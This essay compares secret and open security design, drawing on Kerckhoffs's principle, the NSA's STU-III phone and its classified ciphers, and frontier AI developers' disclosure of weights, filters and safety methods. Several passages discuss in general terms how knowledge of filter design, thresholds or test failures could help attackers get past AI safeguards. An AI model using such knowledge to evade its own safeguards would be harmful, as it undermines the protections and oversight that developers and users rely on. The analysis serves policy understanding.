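# Secret or Open Design for Frontier AI: Lessons from the STU-III and the NSA's Classified Ciphers

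## What a secret design is and what Kerckhoffs's principle asks

People who build security systems have to decide how much of the design to reveal to outsiders. The design is how the system works, such as the algorithm of a cipher or the architecture, training method and filters of an AI model. A government can keep a design secret by classifying it, and a company can do so by treating it as confidential. Builders who choose open design publish it so that anyone can examine it.

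Civilian cryptographers mostly publish their designs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes ciphers for the American government, classified the ones it trusted most, including the key exchange in the STU-III, a secure telephone from 1987. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now face the same choice between publishing and secrecy, and most of them withhold a good deal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third round of a project that scores developers on what they disclose, gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the organisers made the criteria for several questions stricter and added four companies, two of which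 tied for the lowest score. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores in 2025.

People arguing about secrecy in AI borrow vocabulary, sometimes loosely, from a much older argument among cryptographers, so this section starts with ciphers.

### Ciphers, keys and key exchange

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. One of the oldest, the Caesar cipher, moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Moving every letter forward is the design, and the number three is the key, a short secret value that sets the cipher's behaviour and that users can easily replace if it leaks.

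The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave this split its standard mathematical form in 1949. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, pictured a machine with controls on it, where the position of the controls is the key. In his notation a message M becomes a cryptogram E by

E = TᵢM

where i is the key, and the receiver recovers the message by running the transformation backwards, M = Tᵢ⁻¹E. The cipher is the whole family T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, even though the sender uses only one member at a time. The unused members are what protect the message. If the family has a single member, there is no key to guess, and anyone who learns how the machine works can read the message as easily as the person it was for.

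Modern keys are strings of bits. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so a key of k bits has 2 × 2 × … × 2, or 2ᵏ, possible values. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion keys a second would get through them in twenty hours. At 128 bits, the same machine would need around 10¹⁹ years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost no work for the user.

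That arithmetic applies only to an attacker who can do no better than try every key, and a bad design lets the attacker do much better. The simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter according to a scrambled alphabet, has 26 × 25 × … × 1 keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, as many as a key of some 88 bits would give. Yet Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to narrow the possibilities to one message. With a longer text, a patient attacker can usually find that message by counting the most common letters. Key length therefore sets only an upper limit on a cipher's security, and how close the cipher comes to that limit depends on its design.

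Both ends also need the same key before they can talk. Shannon assumed that a messenger would carry it, but a large network would need many messengers. A key exchange is a procedure that lets two machines agree on a fresh key over a line that others may be tapping. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the best-known version in 1976. In an example with small numbers, both sides openly agree on 5 and 23. One side picks a private number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. The first side then computes 19⁶, the second computes 8¹⁵, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 has to work back to one of the private numbers. That is easy with numbers this small, but far beyond ordinary computers when the numbers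 are properly chosen and have six hundred digits or more. A key exchange has its own design, which its owner can publish or classify.

### The rule and its restatement

The rule against relying on a secret design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an article published in a French military journal in January 1883, he set out six requirements for an army cipher for use by telegraph and on the battlefield. He argued that a few people exchanging letters for a while can use almost any ingenious scheme, but army commanders need a method that will serve indefinitely and that they can't change whenever they like. His second requirement was therefore that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.

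By "secrecy", Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices, not of the key. He was concerned less with treachery than with the number of people who would hold this material. Even if every clerk is incorruptible, an army that gives a secret apparatus to many officers risks losing it whenever one of them goes into battle. It therefore ends up trusting ciphers only to its commanders-in-chief, and everyone below them goes without. Kerckhoffs thought this alone was enough to condemn the code dictionary the French army was then using.

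Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that users be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, think that modern readers tend to forget the part about changing keys. That part matters because a captured design is harmless only if the owner can replace the remaining secret. Kerckhoffs doubted, however, that an army could count on changing keys in the middle of a long campaign. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the two requirements together as a general lesson that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

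Shannon compressed the rule into an assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used", now often called Shannon's maxim. He expected readers to find this unrealistic and gave two answers. One is that an analyst who doesn't know which cipher is in use can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. If there are three candidates, the hidden choice adds less than two bits to the key, and even a thousand candidates add only about ten. Hiding which known design you use is therefore worth something, but very little next to a slightly longer key. This answer doesn't cover a design so new that the enemy has never thought of it, and Shannon conceded as much. For that case he had the other answer: the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run it is realistic, since the designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually. (His own paper began as a confidential report,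 which the authorities later declassified.)

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A strong cipher with a secret design can meet this requirement, because it would stay secure if the design leaked. The Caesar cipher doesn't meet it, since anyone who knows the design can easily break the cipher. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2002) observes that the principle doesn't cover whether to publish a design, which is a separate decision with its own benefits and drawbacks. He adds that if an algorithm has to stay secret for the system to be safe, which violates the principle, then the algorithm is really part of the key and its owner should guard it like one.

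Hiding a sound design can even help. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) grants that if engineers use the best available protections and also decline to explain them, an attacker may have a harder time because he must first work out what they are. The paper objects to obscurity as the main protection. The term "security through obscurity" is best reserved for that case, where the protection fails once the design becomes known. People arguing about AI secrecy often confuse the two cases and assume that any company that withholds something relies on secrecy for its security.

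Kerckhoffs wanted more than his rule required. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. One of his reasons was that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give keys away. This is a decent argument for openness, but it is independent of the argument about captured equipment.

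### What an AI developer can withhold

An AI system has many more parts than a cipher, and different people want different ones.

- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. A rival who steals them gets the product without paying for the training, and a would-be misuser gets a copy with no company watching the account. Researchers want them too, for studying what goes on inside.
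- Architecture is the layout of the network: its components, how they connect, how large the whole thing is. Competitors would like to know. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the part of the transparency index that covers such basic facts.
- Training data interests rivals and also copyright holders, who, as Hall and colleagues point out, want notice, credit and payment. Along with computing power, it is where *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* records some of the deepest silence before a model's release.
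- The safety training method is how the developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Another developer could copy it and ship a safer model, while an attacker could comb it for situations that the training missed.
- Filter design covers the separate programs, often models themselves, that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Attackers want to know what the filters look at. So do other developers with the same problem to solve.
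- Filter thresholds are the scores at which a filter blocks. If a filter rates each answer from 0 to 1, the developer might block everything above 0.8. An attacker would like that number, and so would a biologist whose harmless questions keep getting refused.
- Test results show how often the safeguards failed and against what. Regulators and business customers need them to judge the product. An attacker would read a detailed list of failures as a list of suggestions.

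Developers usually disclose part of an item and withhold the rest. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, outlined its planned filters in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of safety commitments first issued in 2023. The filters would score requests and answers in real time, backed by slower monitoring in which a model that is cheap to run passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The policy describes this general design but not the filters' thresholds or training data. Companies also tend to report the results of evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks with little detail on method, so outsiders can't do much to check them.

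Weights need separate treatment, because "open" in AI usually refers to them. Publishing a design tells people how a model works or how its maker built it, but they would still need the data, computers and money to build another. Releasing weights gives people the finished model, and the developer can't take it back. A company could describe its safety training in full without releasing its weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba do something closer to the reverse: both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's transparency index. Released weights do expose the architecture, more or less, since nobody can run the model without it, but they come with no account of the training data or of how the developer taught the model to refuse. On average, the five open-weight developers in the index still disclosed more than the eight others. Weights don't fit neatly into the role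 of a cipher's key, with everything else as the design, because they are long and expensive to replace. Whether an AI system has anything like a key is a separate question.

### Who sees it, and what the secrecy is for

A developer can disclose any of these items to people inside the organisation, to chosen examiners (outsiders who get confidential access in order to test the design), or to everyone. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice for companies that sell general-purpose models, sets different levels of detail for different recipients. Signatories give a brief description of the architecture to regulators and to firms building on the model. They give the number of parameters, to two significant figures, only to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, and only on request. National authorities and the firms building on the model get a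 range. The regulators must keep what they receive confidential. They have a level of access between the company's and the public's, but they are not quite chosen examiners, because reading a form is much less than testing a safeguard.

A developer can publish part of a document and keep the rest secret. When Anthropic released a model under stricter protections in May 2025, it published a redacted account of its safeguards and kept a fuller one inside the company. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives several reasons for the redactions, including that the full version contained proprietary information and information that could help threat actors.

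Those two reasons correspond to two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to prevent misuse, in which people get harmful help from the model, for instance through a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards. The other is to prevent theft or copying of the weights or the methods behind them. Anthropic made a similar distinction that month between its safeguards against jailbreaks and its security measures for the weights. The aims overlap because a thief with the weights can run the model without any filters.

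Kerckhoffs's principle applies fully to a filter that stops working once attackers know how it operates, and the filter's dependence on secrecy is a weakness. The principle hardly applies when a company hides its architecture so that rivals won't copy it, because the design is then the thing being protected, like the message in a cipher system. A company that cites safety when it is mainly worried about competitors confuses these two reasons for secrecy, and so does a critic who quotes Kerckhoffs against a trade secret.

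Someone can accept all of this and still think that frontier AI developers should keep their designs secret, publish them, or show them in confidence to chosen examiners. People who hold any of these positions can agree that safeguards should survive a leak, but they disagree about who should get to see the design. An outsider can't easily tell whether a secret design is sound or has only held up because it hasn't leaked, yet anyone allowed to check it might pass on what they saw.

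## The STU-III, FIREFLY and BATON

The STU-III is a good test of secret design because it put the NSA's classified algorithms into wide use, and there is no public report that anyone broke them. Manufacturers began producing the phone in 1987, and US officials could use it for classified conversations until 31 December 2009. How far that record supports secrecy depends on how the phone worked and who could have found a fault in it.

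### Why the NSA built it

For much of the twentieth century, American phone calls ran through buried cables, and a spy had to reach the cable to tap it. Then AT&T, which ran nearly the whole network, began sending calls between towers by microwave radio, which was cheaper. By the 1970s, microwave carried 70% of its traffic. A microwave beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver on a nearby roof can pick it up. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) recounts that the US government realised during the 1960s that the Soviets were listening to its calls this way, apparently from places including their embassy, two blocks from the White House. In the early 1970s, the Soviets became interested in defence contractors and companies such as IBM.

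President Gerald Ford ordered contractors' circuits in the three most exposed cities moved to cable, and wanted secure microwave links to follow nationwide. Jimmy Carter's administration balked at the estimated cost of $1 billion to $2 billion and at giving the Defense Department control over private networks. It concentrated on protecting the contractors with secure telephones, which encrypt speech before it leaves the building and so keep it private on any line, even a tapped one.

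The first two models were expensive and awkward. The STU-I cost $35,000. Crypto Museum's *STU-III* lists the STU-II at $13,000, while Landau says it cost about half as much as the STU-I. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1999), an internal NSA history that the agency later released in part, reports that the Defense Department set aside $120 million in 1982 for 5,000 STU-IIs. That comes to $24,000 each, though the money may have paid for more than the phones.

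The STU-II was also slow, because each secure call took two calls. Wilmot (1986) explains in *STU-III System Level Description and Network Applications*, a report for the Defense Department, that the phone first dialled a distribution centre for key information and then dialled the other party. According to an earlier volume of the NSA's history, which Landau quotes, even people who had the phone used it only when they had plenty of time or were certain the call would touch on classified matters. By the end of production in 1986, the government and its allies had only about 10,000 STU-IIs.

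Walter Deeley took over communications security at the NSA in 1983. He told Congress that he had ranked the United States "in the top half of the Third World countries" at protecting its communications. NSA's *Walter Deeley*, a short profile, credits him with taking the STU-III from concept to reality within three years, when such projects usually took at least five. He had AT&T, Motorola and RCA build competing models that cost about $2,000 each and could all call one another. Wilmot expected the phone to replace "several thousand" ordinary ones at the Defense Department, but the manufacturers made more than 200,000, by Crypto Museum's count. George W. Bush was using one in a Florida school on 11 September 2001, minutes after the first plane hit.

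### How a secure call worked

A new STU-III had no key in it. Its owner ordered a seed key, which arrived by courier or registered mail on a small plastic device shaped like a door key, with a memory chip inside. Once in the phone, the seed key allowed secure calls only to the central facility that issued keys. During the first call, the facility sent an operational key, which replaced the seed key and let the phone make secure calls to other STU-IIIs.

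Someone could in principle have copied a seed key in transit and used it first. The US Air Force's *Operational Instruction for the Secure Telephone Unit (STU-III) Type 1* (1998) describes a check against this. The facility regularly sent each office a list of the seed keys that phones had traded in, and an official who found a listed key still unused in the safe had to report it at once.

An operational key lasted a year, after which the user phoned the facility for another. The Air Force advised users to call every quarter anyway, because the call also delivered an updated list of compromised keys. Phones could also pass a newer copy of the list to one another during secure calls, so it could reach a phone whose user had not called the facility.

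The plastic device then also served as the crypto ignition key. The phone generated a random number, used it to encrypt the operational key in its memory, and wrote the number onto the device. The simplest way to split a key like this is to compare it with the random number bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the key is 1011 and the random number is 0110, the phone stores 1101. A thief who finds only 1101 or only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still possible. Combining the two in the same way gives back 1011. The STU-III's actual method may have been more elaborate, but it also meant that a thief needed both the phone and its matching device.

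Users therefore had to keep the ignition key and the phone apart. Leaving a key in an unattended phone for more than five minutes was a reportable incident in the US Air Force. Officials who had a STU-III at home but no approved safe had to carry the key at all times and keep it with their credit cards and cash at night.

A STU-III call began as an ordinary, unencrypted phone call. To go secure, both people inserted and turned their ignition keys, and one pressed a button. They then waited about 15 seconds while the phones synchronised and used FIREFLY to agree on a new encryption key for that call. Each phone then digitised speech, at 2,400 bits a second in the basic mode, encrypted it and sent it over the ordinary phone line.

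Each phone also displayed details of the call, including the other phone's organisation, the expiry date of its key and the highest classification the callers could discuss. If a phone with a Secret key called one with a Confidential key, both displayed "CONFIDENTIAL". If the display failed, or showed that the other phone had a compromised key, the callers had to avoid classified subjects. The display identified only the phone, so users still had to judge who was speaking.

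These mechanisms protect keys and replace them when they leak, which is close to Kerckhoffs's third requirement. If a spy stole a phone along with its ignition key, the facility could make hundreds of thousands of other phones stop trusting it by adding one entry to a list. The NSA had good reason to care about keys. In May 1985, while it was developing the STU-III, the authorities arrested John Walker, who had been stealing keys for American cipher equipment and selling them to the Soviets since 1968. Johnson blames the enormous loss of secrets on how widely available the keys were.

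The rules for handling the phones suggest that the NSA expected to lose some of them. With its ignition key removed, a STU-III was unclassified, although the Air Force still tracked it by serial number. Foreign visitors could even make ordinary calls on one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for protecting the government's unclassified data, told buyers in *An Introduction to Secure Telephone Terminals* (1992) that "the entire security of the terminal" rested on protecting the key. The statement is about secure phones in general, but the same bulletin covers the STU-III, with its classified algorithms. The NSA seems to have wanted a phone that satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle and also had a secret design, though the handling rules don't show whether it succeeded.

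### What is public about FIREFLY

Diffie and Hellman's key exchange defeats someone who only listens, but on its own it doesn't defeat someone who can change the messages. Suppose the two sides use the small numbers 5 and 23 again, with private numbers 6 and 15, so that one sends 8 and the other sends 19. An interceptor picks 13, works out that 5¹³ divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 21, and sends 21 to both sides in place of 8 and 19. The first side computes 21⁶ and gets a remainder of 18. The second computes 21¹⁵ and gets 7. The interceptor can work out both keys, from 8¹³ and 19¹³, and can then decrypt each sentence, listen to it and encrypt it again for the other side without either caller noticing.

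To prevent this, each phone needs proof of who sent the number it received. In the STU-III, the proof must have depended somehow on the central facility, because every key the facility issued carried the identifying information that appeared on the other phone's display. Outsiders don't know how the phones checked that this information was genuine, and this is one of the more important unknowns about FIREFLY.

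Johnson says that the STU-III was built on a public-key algorithm, the family to which Diffie and Hellman's method belongs, and that NSA engineers designed it. A censor blacked out the algorithm's name in the copy that the NSA released in 2011. The name was presumably FIREFLY, which had been public for more than twenty years by then. Wilmot's report, which the Defense Department approved for public release, lists keying by "the FIREFLY II algorithm" among the phone's standard features.

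The best-known clue to how FIREFLY works is in the reference list of *Photuris* (Karn and Simpson, 1999), which describes a key exchange for the internet. Two computers first perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange and then prove their identities to each other. Phil Karn and William Simpson named the design after a genus of fireflies. They explain the name in the reference list and add that, according to "informed speculation", FIREFLY is based on very similar design principles. They don't say who was speculating or how well informed those people were. Even if the speculation is right, it wouldn't help much in judging FIREFLY, because a key exchange can follow sound principles and still fail through a bad choice of numbers or a careless identity check.

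### BATON and the cipher nobody has named

FIREFLY only supplied the key for a call. A separate cipher, the traffic cipher, used that key to encrypt the speech. The public record doesn't support the common claim that the original phone's traffic cipher was BATON.

BATON is a classified NSA block cipher, which means it encrypts a message in chunks of fixed size. Like the STU-III's main cipher, it is Type 1, the NSA's former label for equipment approved to protect classified information. Its algorithm has never been made public. Programmers who write software for BATON chips still need to know what data to send them, so a public document, the *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, gives details such as the key and block sizes. A BATON key is always 40 bytes (320 bits) long, and 160 of those bits are a checksum, a value calculated from other data to catch errors. A BATON chip returns an error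 if the checksum in a key is wrong. In one common mode, the cipher works on blocks of 128 bits, with a 24-byte starting value that the chip generates when encrypting.

If the checksum in BATON's 320-bit key depends only on the other 160 bits, an attacker who knows how to calculate it has 2¹⁶⁰ keys to try, not 2³²⁰. That is still about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, far too many to search, though a weakness in the part that the NSA kept secret could give an attacker a shortcut. The standard gives no reason for the checksum, but it may also have been meant to make the cipher harder to study. Someone who got hold of a BATON chip without knowing the rule for calculating the checksum couldn't feed it keys of their own choosing, which is a natural way to start studying an unknown cipher.

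The dates are the first reason to doubt that the STU-III used BATON. Crypto Museum's *BATON* (2016) says that the NSA developed it around 1995, eight years after the phone went into production. The name became public at about that time, perhaps slightly earlier. In the mid-1990s the NSA was defending Clipper, a government encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain with legal authority. McConnell (1994), in *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee*, made the agency's case as its director on 3 May 1994, and senators sent written questions afterwards. In answers about Clipper that may be replies to those questions, the NSA described BATON as an algorithm that could run faster than Skipjack, the cipher inside Clipper. In the same answers it said only that the STU-III used "a classified encryption algorithm", although it was evidently willing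 by then to print BATON's name.

The dates alone don't rule BATON out, because a classified cipher can exist for years before anyone outside hears of it. But there are other reasons to doubt that the STU-III used it. BATON's appeal was its speed, which a phone sending a few thousand bits a second didn't need. Manufacturers also couldn't have made it the only cipher in later models, since those had to work with phones from 1987. Wilmot names the methods of keying and digitising speech but no traffic cipher.

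The mix-up probably comes from the STU-III's successor, the Secure Terminal Equipment (STE). The STE kept its algorithms, including both FIREFLY and BATON, on a removable card. Early STEs could also call STU-IIIs, so people could easily have assumed that the two phones shared a cipher.

The STU-II's cipher, by contrast, has a public name. Crypto Museum's *STU-II* identifies it as SAVILLE, which the NSA developed with its British counterpart, GCHQ. One version of the STU-III could also call STU-IIs, so it must have been able to run SAVILLE, but that doesn't settle which cipher two ordinary STU-IIIs used with each other. According to NIST, a Type 1 STU-III also contained a second classified algorithm, for sensitive but unclassified information. Anyone who says that BATON protected presidents' calls in the 1980s and was never broken is probably crediting it with a different cipher's record.

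### What the lack of a reported break proves

Crypto Museum knows of no report that anyone broke a STU-III. It cautions that foreign services may still have learned a good deal from what people said just before and after the encrypted part of a call, and from records of who called whom. Others claim that this did happen, and that listeners could recognise which lines had STU-IIIs on them. These claims give little detail but are plausible. Every secure call began in the clear, and callers revealed something just by agreeing that they needed to go secure. The US Air Force told its staff to use the secure mode even for unclassified conversations whenever the other person also had a STU-III. Such leaks would not show a weakness in the ciphers, which can't protect what people say before switching them on.

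It is tempting to treat 22 years without a reported break as strong evidence that the design was sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why it may be weak. Suppose that an outsider starts out 90% confident in the design. Suppose also that a flaw in a secret design would stay unreported 95% of the time, and a flaw in a published design only 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A sound design gives nobody a break to report, so its chance of silence is 1. For the secret design,

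P(sound | no report) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.905

and for the published one,

P(sound | no report) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 0.978

Suppose that of a thousand secret designs, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. An outsider who hears of no flaws can rule out only five of the flawed designs, and the other 95 look the same as the sound ones. If the thousand designs were public, the outsider could rule out 80. The outsider's estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw therefore drops from 10% to about 9.5% for a secret design and to about 2.2% for a public one. Nearly all of the outsider's final confidence in the secret design was there at the start.

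The result depends heavily on the 95% chance that a flaw would stay hidden. Someone more impressed by the STU-III's record could fairly challenge that figure, because 22 years is a long time to keep a flaw secret. If a flaw had an independent 5% chance of becoming public each year, it would stay hidden for all 22 years only about 32% of the time. Confidence in the secret design would then rise to about 0.965, much closer to the figure for the published design.

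However, the years weren't separate chances. The people most likely to find a flaw in the STU-III worked for foreign intelligence services, and a service that can read its rival's calls has as much reason to keep quiet in the twentieth year as in the first. The Soviets bought American keys from Walker for 17 years, and until his arrest an outsider counting public reports of compromise would have seen no sign of it. Walker sold keys and didn't expose a flaw in any cipher, but a flaw would have been at least as valuable to the Soviets, and they would have had the same reason to keep it secret. A figure close to 95% seems more reasonable to me than 32%, though it shouldn't be 100%, because a defector or a leaked archive could have exposed a break.

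The 20% also needs defending, because it assumes that capable people study a published design and have reason to announce what they find. If nobody looks, a flaw can stay hidden in a published cipher as easily as in a classified one.

Access also matters, whatever the designer publishes. According to NIST's bulletin, apart from Canada, only the US government and its contractors could buy a STU-III, so an academic couldn't get one to experiment on. Any customer of a publicly sold AI model can attempt a jailbreak, so a weak filter is more likely to be reported even if the developer publishes nothing about it. Theft of a model's weights is more like the STU-III case, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet.

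The NSA's own analysts could attack the design directly, so they didn't have to rely on the absence of reported breaks, and they may have had excellent grounds for trusting it. An outsider who starts out 90% confident that the design is secure is mostly taking the analysts' word for it.

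## The case for keeping designs secret

The NSA trusted its own analysts enough to use ciphers that outsiders hadn't checked, but that trust doesn't explain why it wanted to keep outsiders from checking them. David Boak gave the reasons in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1981), a series of lectures for newcomers to the agency, six years before the STU-III went into production. The lectures were secret, and the government released a fuller text only in 2015. Boak was speaking to colleagues and didn't need to reassure the public, so he was frank about the weak points in the case as well as the strong ones.

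### Why the NSA classified its ciphers

Boak started from the fact that the NSA couldn't prove its ciphers were safe, except for the one-time system. That system needs a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, which makes it impractical for most purposes. The evidence for the NSA's other approved ciphers was that they had resisted every attack its analysts, "with our finite resources and brains", had thought up. Boak wasn't at all sure that Soviet analysts could do no better.

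Secrecy made it harder for attackers to start breaking a cipher. Boak thought that breaking the cipher was the best attack, because it usually needs no burglars or spies and, if it succeeds, exposes everything sent through the system. But the attacker has to know how the cipher works. Boak suspected that this was why the Soviets had reportedly been willing to pay $50,000 for PARKHILL, an American device for encrypting radio conversations. He added that the NSA had never fielded a major system with complete surprise, but that if it did, "we might well be home free for some years" even if the system had a fatal flaw that nobody at the agency knew about.

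This treats secrecy as insurance against the designer's own mistakes. If an adversary can't find a flaw without first learning the design, then

P(break) = P(flaw) × P(adversary learns the design) × P(adversary finds the flaw, given the design)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances over a cipher's lifetime are 10%, 50% and 60%. The chance of a break is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%. Publishing the design raises the second figure to 100% and the result to 6%, so secrecy halves the risk. But publishing may also lower the first figure, the chance of a flaw, if outsiders find flaws in time for them to be fixed. If that chance falls below 5%, publishing is safer. The NSA's argument therefore depends on its analysts missing few flaws that outsiders would have caught. That was easier to believe in 1960 than in 1981, because by Boak's account the agency's near-monopoly on cryptography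 in the United States lasted only until about 1970.

A secret design can also limit the damage from stolen keys. A spy who buys next month's keys may still need the machine, or a description good enough to build a copy, before anyone can use them to read a message. This helps only if the thief can't get both. Boyce, an employee of the contractor TRW and Boak's own example of a recent traitor, reportedly sold keys along with photographs of a cipher machine's circuits.

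The NSA had another reason for secrecy that a civilian designer wouldn't have. It also read other countries' messages, and publishing good ciphers would help those countries build better ones. Colleagues who favoured declassification said the agency had never seen a foreign country use an American design, although it had lost a lot of equipment, some of it in South Vietnam. Boak relayed the reply that a country could benefit without copying a whole machine, by borrowing the alarms, the methods of suppressing stray signals or the circuits that block particular attacks. He also warned against thinking only of the Soviets, who already knew most of this, because less advanced countries had much more to learn.

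Some of Boak's most persuasive evidence came from the NSA's experience as an attacker. The agency spent tens of millions of dollars trying to find out how the Soviets protected their communications, and in more than 30 years it found almost no unclassified Soviet statements on the subject. Boak said this silence greatly delayed some American efforts to read Soviet traffic and defeated others. The NSA was in a good position to know, although Boak didn't try to separate the effect of the silence from that of good Soviet ciphers.

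Finally, colleagues asked Boak why the NSA bothered to classify its equipment when its designers already assumed that an enemy would get hold of it, an argument close to Kerckhoffs's principle. He replied that the loss wasn't certain, that it might come late in the equipment's life, and that losing a design to one or two countries didn't mean losing it to the other 160 or so. The agency therefore kept designs classified even when it knew that it had lost them, and it had evidence of loss for only about half the types in use. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a designer to plan for the enemy getting the machine and still try to delay it.

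### The JAB exercise

Classification also affects how carefully people handle a machine, and the NSA had some evidence of this. During the 1970s it planned to treat much of its battlefield equipment as unclassified when no key was loaded, but still keep track of it. The military tried this with early models of PARKHILL and another voice device, VINSON. Within a few months, people had lost chips and whole machines, shown one at an open convention with Soviets present, and demonstrated others to Boy Scouts. When the NSA complained, nearly everyone asked why the equipment wasn't classified if losing it would do so much harm.

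Agency staff then considered having soldiers guard cipher equipment as they guard rifles, but dropped the idea when they learned that the Defense Department couldn't find many thousands of its rifles. Somebody next suggested guarding the equipment like radios, which were expensive and supposedly well looked after. The NSA ran a test called JAB during a large military exercise in Europe in 1974 to find out whether soldiers protected a radio as well as a classified cipher machine.

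Small teams of Army and Air Force counter-intelligence staff tried to "acquire" both kinds of equipment, which meant getting at least 30 minutes of unrestricted access, long enough to steal a machine, extract its keys or trace its wiring. One team targeted Army units that had NESTOR, a voice encryption device classified Confidential. In a few weeks, it acquired dozens of radios, sometimes along with the jeeps they were mounted in. But when it tried to acquire the NESTORs, soldiers were suspicious and nearly caught the team several times. It acquired only one, on a jeep in a guarded motor pool, at night in a driving snowstorm, when the guard was preoccupied with surviving the weather.

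The other team wanted the KI-1A, a device that helps aircraft identify one another as friendly. The team members posed as NSA technicians with a van full of test equipment. Staff at three airbases in a row let them board aircraft unescorted or handed over the devices for "testing", in one case with the keys still loaded. A custodian then checked their story, and they barely escaped arrest at the next base. Boak reports that Air Force commanders were more upset that the team could have flown away with the planes than that it had gained access to the devices.

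Boak concluded that classification made a substantial difference in the Army and none on the aircraft, where radios and cipher devices sat side by side. That seems right, but the test was small. It also measured how well equipment was guarded, so it can't show whether a secret design makes a cipher harder to break. The NSA wasn't much worried about impostors either. Among many thousands of possible compromises over 30 years, it had no proven case of hostile agents breaking into a guarded place to get cipher material. A foreign service could more safely pay someone like Boyce, who already had access and would take all the risk. Classification protects less against such people, although it makes them easier to prosecute.

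### What secrecy cost the NSA

Boak openly acknowledged that classification made programmes slower and less efficient, and that the NSA had to pay for the barriers it put around the material. The rules also multiplied, and a working group that reviewed them in the early 1970s found at least 55 separate sets of regulations on protecting cipher equipment and documents, some of which contradicted each other.

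The larger worry was that secrecy would reduce security overall, because troops would leave classified equipment in a safe and talk without encryption. When the NSA investigated an apparent case of this, with NESTOR in Vietnam, it found that classification had little to do with the problem. Pilots objected to a delay of up to three-fifths of a second before they could speak, which most of them thought was about three seconds, and the equipment shortened the range of badly tuned radios.

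Boak also admitted that his side exaggerated. People who wanted material classified were, he wrote, "quite capable of asserting irreparable harm where little or none exists", and he cited their past insistence on secret patents for trivial devices. He was equally critical of officials who predicted that whole programmes would collapse unless the NSA declassified them. He thought that neither side should bear the burden of proof and that the decision usually came down to a subjective comparison of unlike things.

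By 1981 the NSA had given up, at least for the time being, on making most battlefield equipment unclassified. Boak expected the question to return, and the STU-III revived much the same idea. The phone was unclassified when its ignition key was removed, although its algorithms stayed secret.

### What AI developers say

In AI, the turn towards secrecy came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's size (175 billion parameters) and an outline of its training data. For GPT-4 it withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

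OpenAI didn't say which reason applied to which item. The parameter count would hardly help someone who wanted GPT-4 to explain how to make a poison, but it would interest a competitor. Publishing training methods arguably lets less careful developers catch up sooner. This argument resembles Boak's worry about teaching other countries, except that OpenAI also stood to make money from the head start.

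Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company declined to describe the routes to a weapon that worried it most, because a description might encourage people to try them. It did describe how it built its filters, and pointed readers to a technical paper with more detail. The developers list prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, have a model generate example conversations of each kind, and train the filter on the examples.

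The companion report on how well the safeguards worked followed a similar pattern. Anthropic kept its detailed threat models internal, and cited confidentiality for withholding its documentation on how the safeguards work when other companies host the model. It also cut trade secrets, information useful to attackers, and some analyses because they were still preliminary. Yet it volunteered a possible weakness that a company relying entirely on obscurity would probably have left out. The filters in use were smaller than the ones outsiders had tested most heavily, and might be easier to get past.

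Anthropic's reason for withholding its list of dangerous routes has no real parallel in Boak's lectures. Publishing a cipher's algorithm does no harm unless somebody finds a flaw in it, but a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could be harmful even if the filters worked perfectly.

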